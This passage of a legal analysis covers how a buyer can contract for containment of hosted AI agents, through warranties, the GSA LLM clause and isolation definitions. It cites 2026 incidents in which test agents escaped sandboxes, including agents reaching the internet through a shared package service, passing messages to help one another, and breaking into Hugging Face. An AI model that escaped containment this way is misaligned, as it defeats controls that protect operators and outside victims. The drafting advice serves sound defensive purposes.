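| Changes | Advance notice of material changes that could affect OpenAI's data | A right to terminate if an update materially weakens security |
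| Network traffic | Non-permitted traffic blocked | The same |

Suppliers must also hand over audit logs and identify critical sub-suppliers when OpenAI asks. They must commission penetration tests every year and share summaries of the results. If a supplier's breach of these measures causes an incident, the supplier reimburses certain response costs, within the contract's liability limits.

Customers can use this in a negotiation, because a vendor that calls 48-hour notice unworkable would be rejecting a term that OpenAI, at least, treats as standard when it is the customer. The argument is weaker for inspections. A supplier can let one important customer inspect its offices, but a vendor with thousands of customers can't let each of them examine its research systems. Those customers could more realistically ask for one independent review, with the results shared among them all.

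Copying the supplier terms word for word would also miss the failures of 2026. OpenAI defines a security incident as one that affects its data within the supplier's systems. Suppose the terms applied to Irregular when an OpenAI model broke into a stranger's website during one of Irregular's tests. The open connection might have breached the duty to block non-permitted traffic, but the break-in would not have triggered the 48-hour notice requirement unless it affected OpenAI's data. A buyer adapting the terms should add any containment failure to the events that require notice.

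### What the government's clause requires

The GSA clause, 552.239-7001, is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The agency issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in the FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause even before October 19 and add it to existing contracts.

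According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agentic system or a similar product, if the model is a material feature and receives or produces government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems.

The clause prevails over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or using a website. If an agency buys a hosted agent, the clause could override some provisions that shift responsibility to the customer, but only those that conflict with it. A vendor's general liability cap might still apply if the clause has no conflicting rule.

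Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. They must use best efforts to vet and oversee those subcontractors, and keep evidence that they did. If compliance depends on how the government sets up the product, the contractor must supply the necessary guidance and technical capability. This last duty is a good model for agent runtimes, where a buyer can undo the vendor's design by choosing "unrestricted" networking. Under a similar duty, the vendor would have to provide a working network restriction and explain how to use it.

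A contractor has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or degrades performance or truthfulness. Will also quotes the government's right to "suspend use of the LLM at any time" and to run automated assessments of the model for safety and other qualities. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. For a contract of Tarnfield's size, the cap would be $300,000.

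Will's account mentions no duty to keep an agent in a sandbox or to restrict its outbound traffic. The June draft did contain "access-restriction safeguards", according to a summary by PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news. Such safeguards could require a vendor to separate one customer's data from another's, but they would do little to protect an outsider whose systems an agent attacks. A buyer should check the full text before citing the clause as a precedent for isolation, because its main features suggest a data protection clause with some AI provisions added.

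### How the clause changed

GSA circulated a first draft of its AI clause in January 2026 and an informal draft in March, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the release just after "the government's very public breakup with Anthropic". GSA planned to add the clause in the next regular update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products.

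GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert the March draft clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The clause covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance standards, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Companies initially had two weeks to comment. After they objected, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and removed the clause from that update, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

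GSA published a revised draft on June 17 that narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to contractors, including protection for trade secrets and preexisting data, a cap on decommissioning costs, and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. But PilieroMazza, another law firm, found the duties "far more detailed and enforceable" for the contractors still covered.

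Much of the remaining dispute was about who had to obey the clause. The June draft attached duties to roles such as developer, operator and integrator. This was a problem for products built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the model's developer may have no relationship with the contractor using it. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for these developers. It also asked for narrower government ownership of data and intellectual property, and for time to phase the rules in. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

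The final version largely follows Nvidia's principle. GSA removed the definitions of the roles and limited flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. It also dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a 2025 executive order that commenters had found hard to apply. But not every change favored industry. GSA also removed a limit in the June draft that let the government suspend a model only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed".

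Most reactions expressed relief. In *‘Hallelujah’*, a second FedScoop article, Will (2026) quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who called the terms "a significant improvement". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several areas that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

GSA wrote the June draft before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. That may help explain why the clause concentrates on what vendors do with government data, the established concern when drafting began. Comments closed on August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

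### The clause on the facts of 2026

If a federal agency had bought an agent service from OpenAI under the final clause before July, the 72-hour duty would probably not have applied when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were in a research environment, and there is no sign that they touched government data. It is also unclear whether the seven-day duty would have applied, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a test but had not weakened them in the product the agency was using.

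Flow-down would have missed Irregular for a similar reason. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. Nvidia's principle makes sense for confidentiality, but it excludes an evaluator that holds none of the buyer's data and can still let a model get onto the internet. The June draft's role-based approach might have come closer to covering Irregular, although its roles also related to models that process government data.

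The right to suspend would have worked best. An agency that read about the break-in on July 21 could have stopped using the model that day without proving a breach. But it would have depended on OpenAI's public statement to know it had a reason to stop.

The clause is stronger when the agent runtime fails. If an agency's agent sent government files to an address off its allowlist, the vendor would probably have violated the data handling rules and would owe notice within 72 hours. If the agent instead damaged a third party's website without disclosing any government data, it would be much less clear whether the vendor had violated the clause or owed notice. The change notice would also have limited value in the Tarnfield example, where the vendor installed an update without knowing it was flawed. Even for a known change, a seven-day deadline could let an agent work under weaker controls for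 a week before the buyer heard about them. OpenAI's requirement that its own suppliers give advance notice is better.

### What a private buyer can copy

A distributor that spends $1.2 million a year can't impose a clause on OpenAI. Even GSA took about eight months and several drafts to produce its version, and it narrowed the scope substantially. But some parts of the clause would burden a vendor much less than others, and a customer doesn't need much leverage to get those.

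Precedence over the vendor's other terms is a small request by itself, since Tarnfield would only be asking OpenAI to apply its own ranking of documents consistently. The two sides would mainly negotiate what goes into the order form. Anthropic can update its standard terms on 30 days' notice, but any other amendment requires both sides' signatures. A buyer on those terms would want a signed amendment stating that later updates can't reduce the containment warranty.

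Notice should also be achievable. A vendor that sells to the government needs a process for identifying material changes and reporting them within a week. Sending the same notice to private customers would add little work. The vendor will object more strongly to reporting incidents in its test environment, because a notice to thousands of customers is in effect a public announcement. Tarnfield could offer to keep the notice confidential for a short period while the vendor repairs the flaw and contacts the victims.

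Tarnfield can stop using its agent at any time, but OpenAI's standard fees are non-refundable and minimum commitments are non-cancellable, so a month's pause would cost Tarnfield about $100,000 for a service it wasn't using. Anthropic's published terms let a customer terminate at any time, but give it no way to pause the contract and keep its negotiated protections. A private version of the government's right to suspend would have to stop the fees as well. For example, the clause could read: "After a containment failure, Buyer may suspend its use of the agent runtime and will owe no fees until Vendor confirms in writing that it has corrected the cause."

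Vendors will resist this more than a duty to give notice, especially if a failure in a test environment lets every customer stop paying at once. Tarnfield could accept a narrower trigger, such as a failure in the agent runtime or in a control that the runtime shares with the test environment. That would exclude most of the Irregular cases, but those cases posed little direct risk to a customer's own agent.

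The government's right to assess the model is harder for a buyer to copy. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", so a security team at Tarnfield that checked without permission whether its agent could get past the allowlist might breach the contract. A breach would also expose Tarnfield to claims for indirect loss, because OpenAI's exclusion of such claims does not protect a customer that breaks these restrictions. Tarnfield should get written permission to test its own agent's network controls, with agreed dates and limits. A vendor has good reasons to refuse unlimited attacks on infrastructure that other customers share, but much less reason to refuse a harmless attempt to contact an address that should be blocked.

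## How a statement about containment becomes binding

Vendors describe their containment in sales emails, security pages and manuals as well as in contracts. US law can turn one of those descriptions into a warranty even if the vendor never uses the word. But that rule comes from a code on the sale of goods, and a hosted agent probably doesn't count as goods, so Tarnfield may have to write into its contract some protections that a buyer of goods would get automatically.

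### What counts as an express warranty

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that almost every state has adopted, governs most US sales of goods. Under section 2-313, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample. The statement must become "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to say "warrant" or "guarantee", or even intend to give a warranty, but opinion or praise alone is not enough.

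"The sandbox blocks all traffic to destinations off your allowlist" is a statement of fact, while "industry-leading isolation" is praise. OpenAI's July description of its test environment as "highly isolated" falls between the two, because "highly" sounds like an opinion but the network limits OpenAI described with it were facts that someone could check.

The official comments to the section, which the Hawaii State Legislature reprints as *Comments to Official Text*, make "basis of the bargain" fairly easy to satisfy. Under them, what a seller says about the goods during negotiations is part of the deal unless the seller proves otherwise, so the buyer need not show that it relied on any particular statement. Technical specifications can also count as descriptions. In a Hawaii case that the legislature summarizes, a seller breached an express warranty by delivering a crane with 24-inch treads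 when the contract described them as 30 inches wide. Advertisements did not become warranties in that case because there was no evidence that the buyer had read them or knew about them.

### What a disclaimer can cancel

Section 2-316, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* on the New York State Senate's site, makes express warranties much harder to remove than implied ones. Implied warranties are promises that the law adds, such as that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and the words "as is" normally remove them. For an express warranty, a court must read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can. If it can't, the disclaimer has no effect where the two conflict.

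The drafters wanted to protect buyers from "unexpected and unbargained language of disclaimer", according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* for this section. They reasoned that a buyer who pays a real price rarely means to get an empty promise in return.

A Pennsylvania opinion on the site of the Lycoming Law Association (2000) concerned a machine that Rood bought at auction after a flyer and the seller had described a complete major engine overhaul. The bidding cards said "as is". The court held that the description was an express warranty and that "as is" did not cancel it, and awarded Rood $5,000. It also suggested that the two statements might not conflict, because the seller could be promising an overhauled engine and nothing about the rest of the machine. Similarly, the vendor of a hosted agent might supply its invoice matching "as is" while promising that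 the agent can't connect to anything off the allowlist.

Under Section 2-316, a disclaimer usually can't cancel an express warranty in the contract. But the section makes an exception for the parol evidence rule, which limits the use of earlier statements to change a final written contract. An entire-agreement clause, which states that the written contract contains everything the parties agreed to, can therefore keep a salesperson's promise out of the contract.

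### Why a hosted agent may not be goods

Article 2 applies to transactions in goods, a category that software has never fitted neatly. Courts routinely ask whether a software contract is mainly for goods or services, as Gottlieb (2015) explains in *Installation Failure*. New York courts have treated software purchases as sales of goods, which both sides accepted in a 2026 case. But a buyer of hosted software normally gets no copy, and *Definitions* (2026), on the New York State Senate's site, defines a sale as the passing of title for a price. UC Berkeley's *Uniform Commercial Code & Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* notes that many courts have nevertheless treated commercial software licenses as sales.

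The closest case to Tarnfield's is probably *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.*, which the Eastern District of Wisconsin decided in 2022. Marquette used Kuali's hosted software to apply for a federal grant. A bug counted some entries twice and pushed the budget over the $3.75 million maximum, and the agency rejected the application. Marquette sought nearly $4.5 million. Its contract limited the remedy for breach of warranty to termination and a refund of prepaid fees, so it argued that the UCC applied and entitled it to more.

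The court found that the contract was mainly for services. Kuali's software was free, and Marquette paid more than $37,000 a year because it lacked the staff or equipment to run the software itself. The UCC therefore did not apply, and the contract's limits stood. Classifying the contract as services let Marquette bring a negligence claim that Wisconsin law would have barred in a sale of goods, but that claim also failed because the contract excluded indirect losses under any legal theory.

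A vendor that hosts an open-weight model for its customers is in almost the same position as Kuali. Tarnfield's vendor could be different if it sells access to a model that nobody can download, since the software is then worth a lot by itself. Even so, Tarnfield pays for an agent that works every night on the vendor's machines, and a court would probably call that a service. The market may be moving further toward services. According to Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), most AI deals have used the hosted-software model, but sophisticated buyers now want terms closer to those of a service contract, including performance warranties. Those terms are worth having, but they make it harder to argue that the buyer bought goods.

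Some states have recently changed how they treat mixed deals. Under the older tests, Article 2 applied to a mixed deal "either in full or not at all", according to an official comment quoted in Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services*. Since January 2024, the California Commercial Code's *Section 2102* (2025) has applied the rules that relate mainly to goods to the goods part of a deal, even when that part is the smaller one. New York's old scope rule expired on June 3, 2026, and the New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Scope; Certain Security and Other Transactions Excluded From This Article* (2026) now also provides for these "hybrid" transactions.

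The change would help Tarnfield if the vendor also sold it a device to install in its warehouse, because the vendor's statements about the device could be warranties under Article 2. It would help much less if the agent runtime failed. A deal that includes no sale of goods isn't a hybrid.

### What the common law supplies

Outside Article 2, Tarnfield would rely on the common law of contract. A clear promise in a signed contract binds the vendor under either system. The difference matters more for vague contracts and for statements outside the contract. Tarnfield would have no statutory presumption that sales talk is part of the deal, and no section 2-316 to settle a conflict between a warranty and a disclaimer. A court would interpret the contract as a whole and would usually prefer a specific promise to a general disclaimer, but the vendor would have more room to argue.

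The implied warranties for goods also cease to apply. Many states instead require a service provider to use reasonable care. That would be little help against a vendor that tested its sandbox carefully if the sandbox failed because of an unknown flaw.

The common law can also be more forgiving of small departures from the contract. Gottlieb cites a 1921 New York case in which a builder was not liable for installing a different brand of pipe than the contract specified, because the pipe was just as good. A vendor that promised one kind of sandbox and used another could make a similar argument. Tarnfield should therefore make clear that the result it is buying is blocked traffic, regardless of which product the vendor uses.

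In guidance on technology contracts for transit agencies, the National Academies recommend that the parties specify the body of law as well as the state. A clause that says only "New York law governs" leaves open whether Article 2 applies. But choosing Article 2 for a service could bring in many rules about delivery and inspection that don't fit. It would be simpler to copy the protection Tarnfield wants into the contract, for example: "The statements in Annex A are express warranties whether or not the Uniform Commercial Code applies, and no disclaimer in this Agreement limits them."

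### Can a buyer sue on a promise it doubted?

Any company that bought an AI agent in late 2026 had reason to doubt a containment warranty. The leading New York case on whether such doubt matters arose from a 1984 agreement by CBS to buy twelve consumer magazines from Ziff-Davis for $362.5 million. Ziff-Davis warranted that the magazines' financial statements were fair and followed accounting rules. Before the closing, CBS's accountants concluded that the warranty was untrue. Ziff-Davis replied that the complaint had no merit and threatened to enforce its rights if CBS backed out. They closed after agreeing in writing that neither gave up any rights by doing so, and CBS then sued for breach of warranty.

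The lower courts dismissed the warranty claim because CBS hadn't believed the statements, but the New York Court of Appeals reinstated it in *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co.* (1990). The court said a buyer must show that it was buying the seller's promise, but need not show that it thought the promise was true. It adopted Judge Learned Hand's view that a warranty is, in effect, a promise to cover the buyer's loss if the stated fact is false, which a buyer with doubts has more reason than most to pay for.

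Judge Bellacosa dissented. CBS had investigated, found the problem and had a right to walk away, so in his view it took a business risk and then tried to get its money back in court. This objection is reasonable when a buyer has confirmed that a statement is false, but less convincing when the buyer only suspects that a control might fail.

Later decisions complicated the rule. In 1997 the Second Circuit's *Rogath v. Siebenmann* concerned a $570,000 painting, supposedly by Francis Bacon, whose seller had warranted that he knew of no challenge to its authenticity. Following its earlier decision in *Galli v. Metz*, the court held that the buyer's claim depended on how he had learned of any doubts. If the seller disclosed the facts that made the warranty false, the buyer gave up the claim by going ahead with the purchase, unless he expressly preserved his rights. If the buyer learned those facts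 from someone else, or they were common knowledge, he could still sue. The court sent the case back for trial over what the seller had said on the phone, and treated anything a Tate Gallery curator might have told the buyer as immaterial.

Kwestel's *Express Warranty as Contractual* complains that these two decisions confused the law. The 2026 disclosures support that criticism. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in on its website on July 21, and the law firm Faegre Drinker reported it in its *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) two weeks later. Under *Rogath*, a buyer that read only the briefing might be better off than one that read OpenAI's statement. The test is also unclear when a seller's disclosure becomes common knowledge, because its two halves then give different answers.

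The wording of the warranty could avoid most of this problem. Suppose Tarnfield signs with OpenAI in September 2026 after reading everything the company has published. If OpenAI warrants that the agent runtime "will block" egress to destinations off the allowlist, the disclosures don't make that promise false, because they describe the failure of a different environment earlier in the year. The Court of Appeals held that a buyer's doubts about a seller's ability to perform do not release the seller, so Tarnfield would have a strong claim if the runtime failed the following spring.

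A warranty about the past is riskier. If OpenAI warranted that none of its models had left a test environment in the previous year, Tarnfield would know from OpenAI that this was false and would probably have waived the breach. The position is different if the buyer does not know about an incident. A buyer that signed with Anthropic in August could have asked for a warranty that there had been no containment failures except the three Anthropic had announced. A fourth, which Anthropic disclosed in September, would have made that warranty false. The buyer could have sued even though Anthropic had made an honest mistake, but it might have struggled to show any loss.

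These cases also create a problem for careful buyers. Kohel sensibly advises companies to make AI suppliers demonstrate verified containment controls, and not to rely solely on safety filters. But if a vendor's demonstration or completed questionnaire reveals a weakness, the vendor could later argue that the buyer accepted it by signing. The vendor could make the same argument at each renewal if it reported a failure during the previous term.

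Tarnfield can protect itself with a clause that preserves its rights regardless of what it knows. The clause might read, "Buyer's knowledge of any containment failure or weakness, from any source and at any time, does not limit its rights under the containment warranty." In *Pegasus Management Co., Inc. v. Lyssa, Inc.* (1998), the District of Massachusetts ruled that the contracts before it let the buyers recover even if they had known at the closing that the warranted facts were untrue. If Tarnfield already disputes a statement, it should also say so in writing before it signs, as CBS did.

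The law outside New York may be less generous to buyers. LexisNexis' *Drafting Landmines* describes a three-way split among US courts on whether a buyer must show reliance, so the choice of governing law can determine whether a buyer's doubts matter.

### Four statements to Tarnfield

Suppose Tarnfield receives four statements about the agent runtime before it signs a contract governed by New York law. The contract states that the service comes "as is", that the vendor "disclaims all warranties, express or implied", and that the document is the parties' "entire agreement". All the wording is illustrative.

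| Statement | Illustrative wording | Does it survive as a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales email | "Our agents can't connect to anything you haven't approved." | Probably not |
| Security web page | "Every agent runs in an isolated sandbox with restricted network access." | Probably not |
| Product documentation, incorporated by reference in the order form | "In limited mode, the agent runtime blocks all egress except to destinations on the allowlist." | Probably |
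| Signed annex | "Vendor warrants that, throughout the Term, the agent runtime will block all egress except to destinations on the Allowlist." | Yes |

The email is the clearest statement a manager at Tarnfield is likely to remember, and it is specific enough to be an express warranty under section 2-313. But the entire-agreement clause shows that the parties meant the written contract to be complete, so a court would probably exclude the email. A similar email sent after signing might not be binding either. Under Article 2, a later assurance can modify a contract even if the buyer gives nothing new in return. But the Fifth Circuit refused to let a salesman's later analysis of cost savings change a warranty, because the contract required written consent from an authorized officer.

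Tarnfield could still claim that the vendor used the email to trick it into signing. New York courts have allowed evidence of fraud despite a general disclaimer, but a specific statement that the buyer did not rely on particular assurances will generally block a fraud claim, as in a property sale case reported by the New York Appellate Digest (2019). The law firm Paul Weiss discusses an exception for facts peculiarly within the seller's knowledge, which might apply here because Tarnfield can't inspect the vendor's network. But Tarnfield would have to prove that the vendor knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. It would have no fraud claim if the email was true when the salesperson sent it and an update broke the controls eight months later.

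Buyers sometimes hear that the standard documents already contain everything the salesperson promised. In *River Supply, Incorporated v. Oracle America, Inc. et al* (N.D. Cal.), the customer alleged that Oracle's team had told it this about a cloud subscription, and it signed without hiring a lawyer. Tarnfield should ask the salesperson to point to the sentence that contains the promise, and put the email in an annex if there isn't one.

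The entire-agreement clause is also an obstacle to relying on the web page. In addition, Tarnfield may not be able to show that anyone there read the page before signing, and "restricted" doesn't specify what the sandbox blocks. Web marketing can sometimes bind a seller. LexBlog describes *Rottner v. AVG*, in which a federal court treated a computer tune-up program as goods and considered marketing claims that went beyond the license. A distributor with a negotiated contract for a hosted service is in a weaker position than the buyer of that program. The page would be more likely to bind the seller if the contract defined "documentation" broadly enough to include it, as OpenAI's arguably does.

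The entire-agreement clause does not exclude the documentation, because the order form makes it part of the agreement. The disclaimer is a bigger threat to Tarnfield's claim. Under Article 2, the sentence about limited mode would be a technical description, which a general disclaimer could not cancel. Under the common law, the vendor could argue that the manual only explains how the product normally works. Tarnfield would reply that if the manual creates no obligations, the vendor could deliver almost anything for $1.2 million a year. Kuali's contract supports that reply, because it defined its services "as described in the Documentation". An order form stating that the service "will conform to" the attached copy of the manual would be safer. Because the manual's sentence covers only limited mode, Tarnfield has no claim under it if its own staff switch the agent to unrestricted networking.

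The annex is the strongest of the four because it is part of the agreement, uses the word "warrants", and covers the whole term. The vendor's only real argument is that it disclaimed "all warranties, express or implied" in the same contract. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the annex pointless, but Tarnfield can avoid the dispute by adding "except as stated in Annex A" to the disclaimer.

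### The same statements under English law

In English law, calling a promise a "warranty" can weaken it. A buyer can claim damages for breach of a warranty but cannot end the contract, as it could for any breach of a condition, which is a more important term. Since the *Hongkong Fir* case of 1962, courts have treated many terms as neither, and allowed termination only if the breach deprives the other side of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. One night of open egress might not meet that test. A contract under English law should therefore state that the buyer may terminate after a containment failure, whatever the contract calls the promise.

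English law gives more protection to a buyer whose only assurance is an email. An entire-agreement clause can stop the email from becoming a term of the contract, but does not by itself exclude liability for misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that induces someone to sign. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, Tarnfield would not have to prove fraud, and the vendor would owe damages unless it proved that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. But the statement must have been false when Tarnfield signed, so this claim too would fail if the statement became false only after an update in the eighth month. It would also fail if the buyer already knew the truth, because the statement would not have induced it to sign.

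A disclaimer that is valid under section 2-316 can be unenforceable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. If a business buys on the vendor's written standard terms, the vendor can exclude or limit its liability for breach only so far as the term is reasonable. The 1967 Act applies the same test to terms that exclude liability for misrepresentation. The vendor must prove that the term is reasonable. The court considers what the parties knew, or should have known, when they made the contract, their relative bargaining strength, and whether the buyer could have gone elsewhere.

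After July 2026 both sides of an AI contract know that containment can fail. The vendor could argue that Tarnfield accepted an obvious risk and could have insured against it. Tarnfield could argue that only the vendor could inspect and repair the boundary, and that the vendor's main competitors offered similar terms. Tarnfield probably has the better argument against a total exclusion, but English courts are reluctant to release experienced businesses from terms they negotiated. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's exclusion of indirect losses for roughly that reason.

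A buyer that negotiates heavily may no longer be dealing on the vendor's standard terms, and the Act's main control on exclusions of contract liability then does not apply. An American distributor also can't get that protection just by choosing English law, because the control does not cover contracts that would be governed by foreign law without that choice.

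## Drafting the isolation clause

The isolation clause turns a general promise of containment into wording that a buyer can enforce. The parties have to define the environment, draw its boundary, decide what counts as a containment failure, and choose the standard the vendor must meet. A strict standard gives the buyer little protection if the definitions are narrow, so it makes sense to write the definitions first. The sample wording here is illustrative.

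### The environment

The definition of the agent runtime should depend on which systems carry out the agent's actions, because the model itself often runs outside the sandbox. Tarnfield's order form could read: "'Agent Runtime' means every computer, network and service that Vendor, or anyone acting for Vendor, uses to carry out an agent's actions for Buyer, from the start of set-up until the session ends."

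The words "anyone acting for Vendor" cover an outside company that hosts the sandbox, and "service" covers supporting systems such as a package server. The reference to set-up closes a gap like the one in Codex, whose set-up scripts run with open internet access. SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, includes a principle of "continuous protection", under which a system stays protected even while it starts up or shuts down. A vendor that needs an open connection during set-up can list it as an exception.

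The test environment needs its own definition, which should not depend on which product the buyer uses. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) advises customers to define "Model" as the specific model the vendor provides, including its versions. That works for promises about the product's performance. But a warranty about "the Models" would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never intended to release, or the internal research model involved in one of Anthropic's July cases.

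Tarnfield could instead write: "'Test Environment' means any environment in which Vendor, or anyone acting for Vendor, trains or evaluates a model, whether or not Vendor offers that model to customers." The phrase "anyone acting for Vendor" covers an evaluation partner such as Irregular.

### The boundary

The boundary separates the environment from every system not on an agreed list. Morgan Lewis recommends that the service description name the systems the AI touches and the guardrails that apply. Tarnfield can list the three entries on its allowlist.

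The list does not settle whether an agent may reach one system through another, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. If a contract listed that service as permitted but did not address systems reached through it, the vendor could argue that its agents had contacted only a permitted system. NIST's engineering principles suggest the more cautious view that a combination of components is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy of them.

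The clause could therefore read: "An agent may contact only the Permitted Systems in Annex B, whether directly or through any other system that Vendor controls." The words "that Vendor controls" protect the vendor. When Tarnfield's agent loads the central bank's exchange rates, the bank's servers may contact other systems, and the vendor can't take responsibility for those connections.

### Isolated from whom?

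Vendors use "isolated" to mean at least two things. Separation between customers keeps Tarnfield's data away from the vendor's other customers. Separation from the internet limits which outsiders an agent can reach. A vendor can provide either one without the other.

Anthropic's tests, for example, ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, according to Anthropic, but the models still got into strangers' systems. The reverse could happen in an agent runtime with no internet connection if Tarnfield's agent left its supplier prices in shared storage and another customer's agent found them. *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (National Law Review, 2026) recommends a warranty that the vendor will not commingle a customer's data, prompts or inputs with those of others. Tarnfield should ask for that warranty, though it would not have protected Hugging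 Face.

OpenAI also intended most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, but agents left messages in the package service that helped others reach the internet. A buyer with one invoice agent may not care about this separation. It would matter more if Tarnfield gave a second agent access to payroll.

It is safer to put each promise in its own sentence than to rely on one adjective:

- "No agent working for Buyer will share storage, memory or credentials with an agent working for another customer."
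- "No agent will contact a system outside the Boundary."
- "Agents that Buyer assigns to separate tasks will exchange data only through the channels in Annex B."

### What counts as a containment failure

A suitable definition is, "'Containment Failure' means any contact between an agent or model and a system outside the Boundary, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone suffers loss."

"Contact" is a better word than "escape" because contact is easier to establish, since nobody has to decide what the model intended. Anthropic stated in July that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment in any of the three cases, and a vendor could make the same point to avoid a warranty against escapes. "Unauthorized access" is also weaker than "contact". Kohel warns that the concept becomes difficult to apply when an autonomous system causes the damage.

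The definition doesn't require loss because harmless contact can be an early warning. For example, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. But the definition should exclude attempts that the controls block, because otherwise the vendor would be in breach even when its sandbox worked.

An agent can also do serious harm without leaving the boundary. Suppose Tarnfield's agent uses its accounting login to change a supplier's bank details. It has contacted only a permitted system, so there is no containment failure. A drafter could broaden the definition of containment failure to cover this, but a separate term is clearer: "'Unpermitted Action' means any action by an agent on a Permitted System that Annex B does not allow." For the accounting system, the annex would allow the agent to read invoices and purchase orders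 and to write a list of mismatches. Mayer Brown (2026) similarly advises that the scope of work for AI integration projects specify which decisions the agent may make and where a person must still review them.

### Three forms of warranty

Once the definitions are in place, the parties can choose among three standards.

| Form | Illustrative wording | What the buyer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Vendor warrants that no agent or model will contact a system outside the Boundary." | The contact happened |
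| Controls | "Vendor warrants that the controls in Annex C are in place and working throughout the Term." | A listed control was missing or not working |
| Diligence | "Vendor warrants that it will take reasonable measures, consistent with industry standards, to prevent Containment Failures." | The vendor did less than a careful vendor would have done |

The next table applies them to fact patterns based on the events of 2026. It assumes that the clause covers the environment in question and that the vendor promises in Annex C a filter that denies traffic by default, no direct internet connection, and a check of every connection before use.

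| Form | Unknown flaw in a shared service | Environment wrongly left connected | Harm through a permitted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Controls | Depends on how the annex describes the filter | Breach | No breach, unless the annex limits what the agent can do with the tool |
| Diligence | Probably no breach at first; stronger claim after a warning | Probably breach | Uncertain |

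The result for an unknown flaw is least predictable under the controls warranty. If the annex reads "Vendor will install and maintain an egress filter", the vendor has kept its promise even though agents got around the filter. If it reads "the egress filter will block all traffic except to Permitted Systems", the filter did not work as described and the vendor is in breach. The second wording gives the buyer something close to an outcome warranty. Vendors' lawyers will notice this, but a buyer that can't get an outcome warranty should still try to get the word "block" into the annex.

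A diligence claim on the same facts would grow stronger over time. A careful company can run a commercial product with a flaw that nobody has found, but continuing after an alert, as OpenAI did in June, is harder to defend.

The open connection is the easiest case for a buyer. Anthropic listed measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including careful validation of every internet path before testing and real-time monitoring of the logs. A buyer could base a diligence claim on that list. The vendor's best defense would be to rely on the phrase "industry standards". Irregular's environments were wrongly connected during tests for four leading developers, so the vendor could argue that its precautions were no worse than anyone else's. A clause that requires "reasonable measures" without mentioning industry standards is therefore safer for the buyer.

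None of the forms deals well with harm done through a permitted tool. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access in its test and found that the model did not escape its sandbox. A vendor in the Institute's position would not have breached even an outcome warranty.

For this pattern, Tarnfield needs a promise about the tool, such as "The accounting tool that Vendor provides to the agent can read invoices but cannot approve payments or change supplier records." An engineer can test that. A promise that the agent will use good judgment is much harder to test, and few vendors would give it. The promise about the tool would still need an exception for cases where Tarnfield connects the agent through a different tool with wider permissions.

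### Can a vendor promise against unknown flaws?

Vendors object that nobody can promise to prevent failures caused by unknown flaws. They are right about the engineering. NIST's catalog warns that it is "unrealistic to expect" complex systems to remain secure in contexts their developers did not envision. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* reports that vendors avoid guaranteeing particular outcomes and consider open-ended liability for AI errors hard to reconcile with their fees.

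A warranty assigns responsibility for a loss and is not a prediction that the loss will never occur. The New York Court of Appeals took this approach in the CBS case. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes went further and described contracts in general as a way of taking on risk, in which someone who promises an event must pay if it does not happen. A vendor can honestly sign an outcome warranty while expecting its sandbox to fail once in ten years, provided its price accounts for that.

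If the vendor doesn't bear the loss, it falls on Tarnfield or its supplier, neither of which chose the package service or can repair it. The vendor controls what its own sandboxes can reach. Morgan Lewis warns against turning a vendor into "an insurer of decisions it cannot control", but that warning concerns what customers do with AI-generated work.

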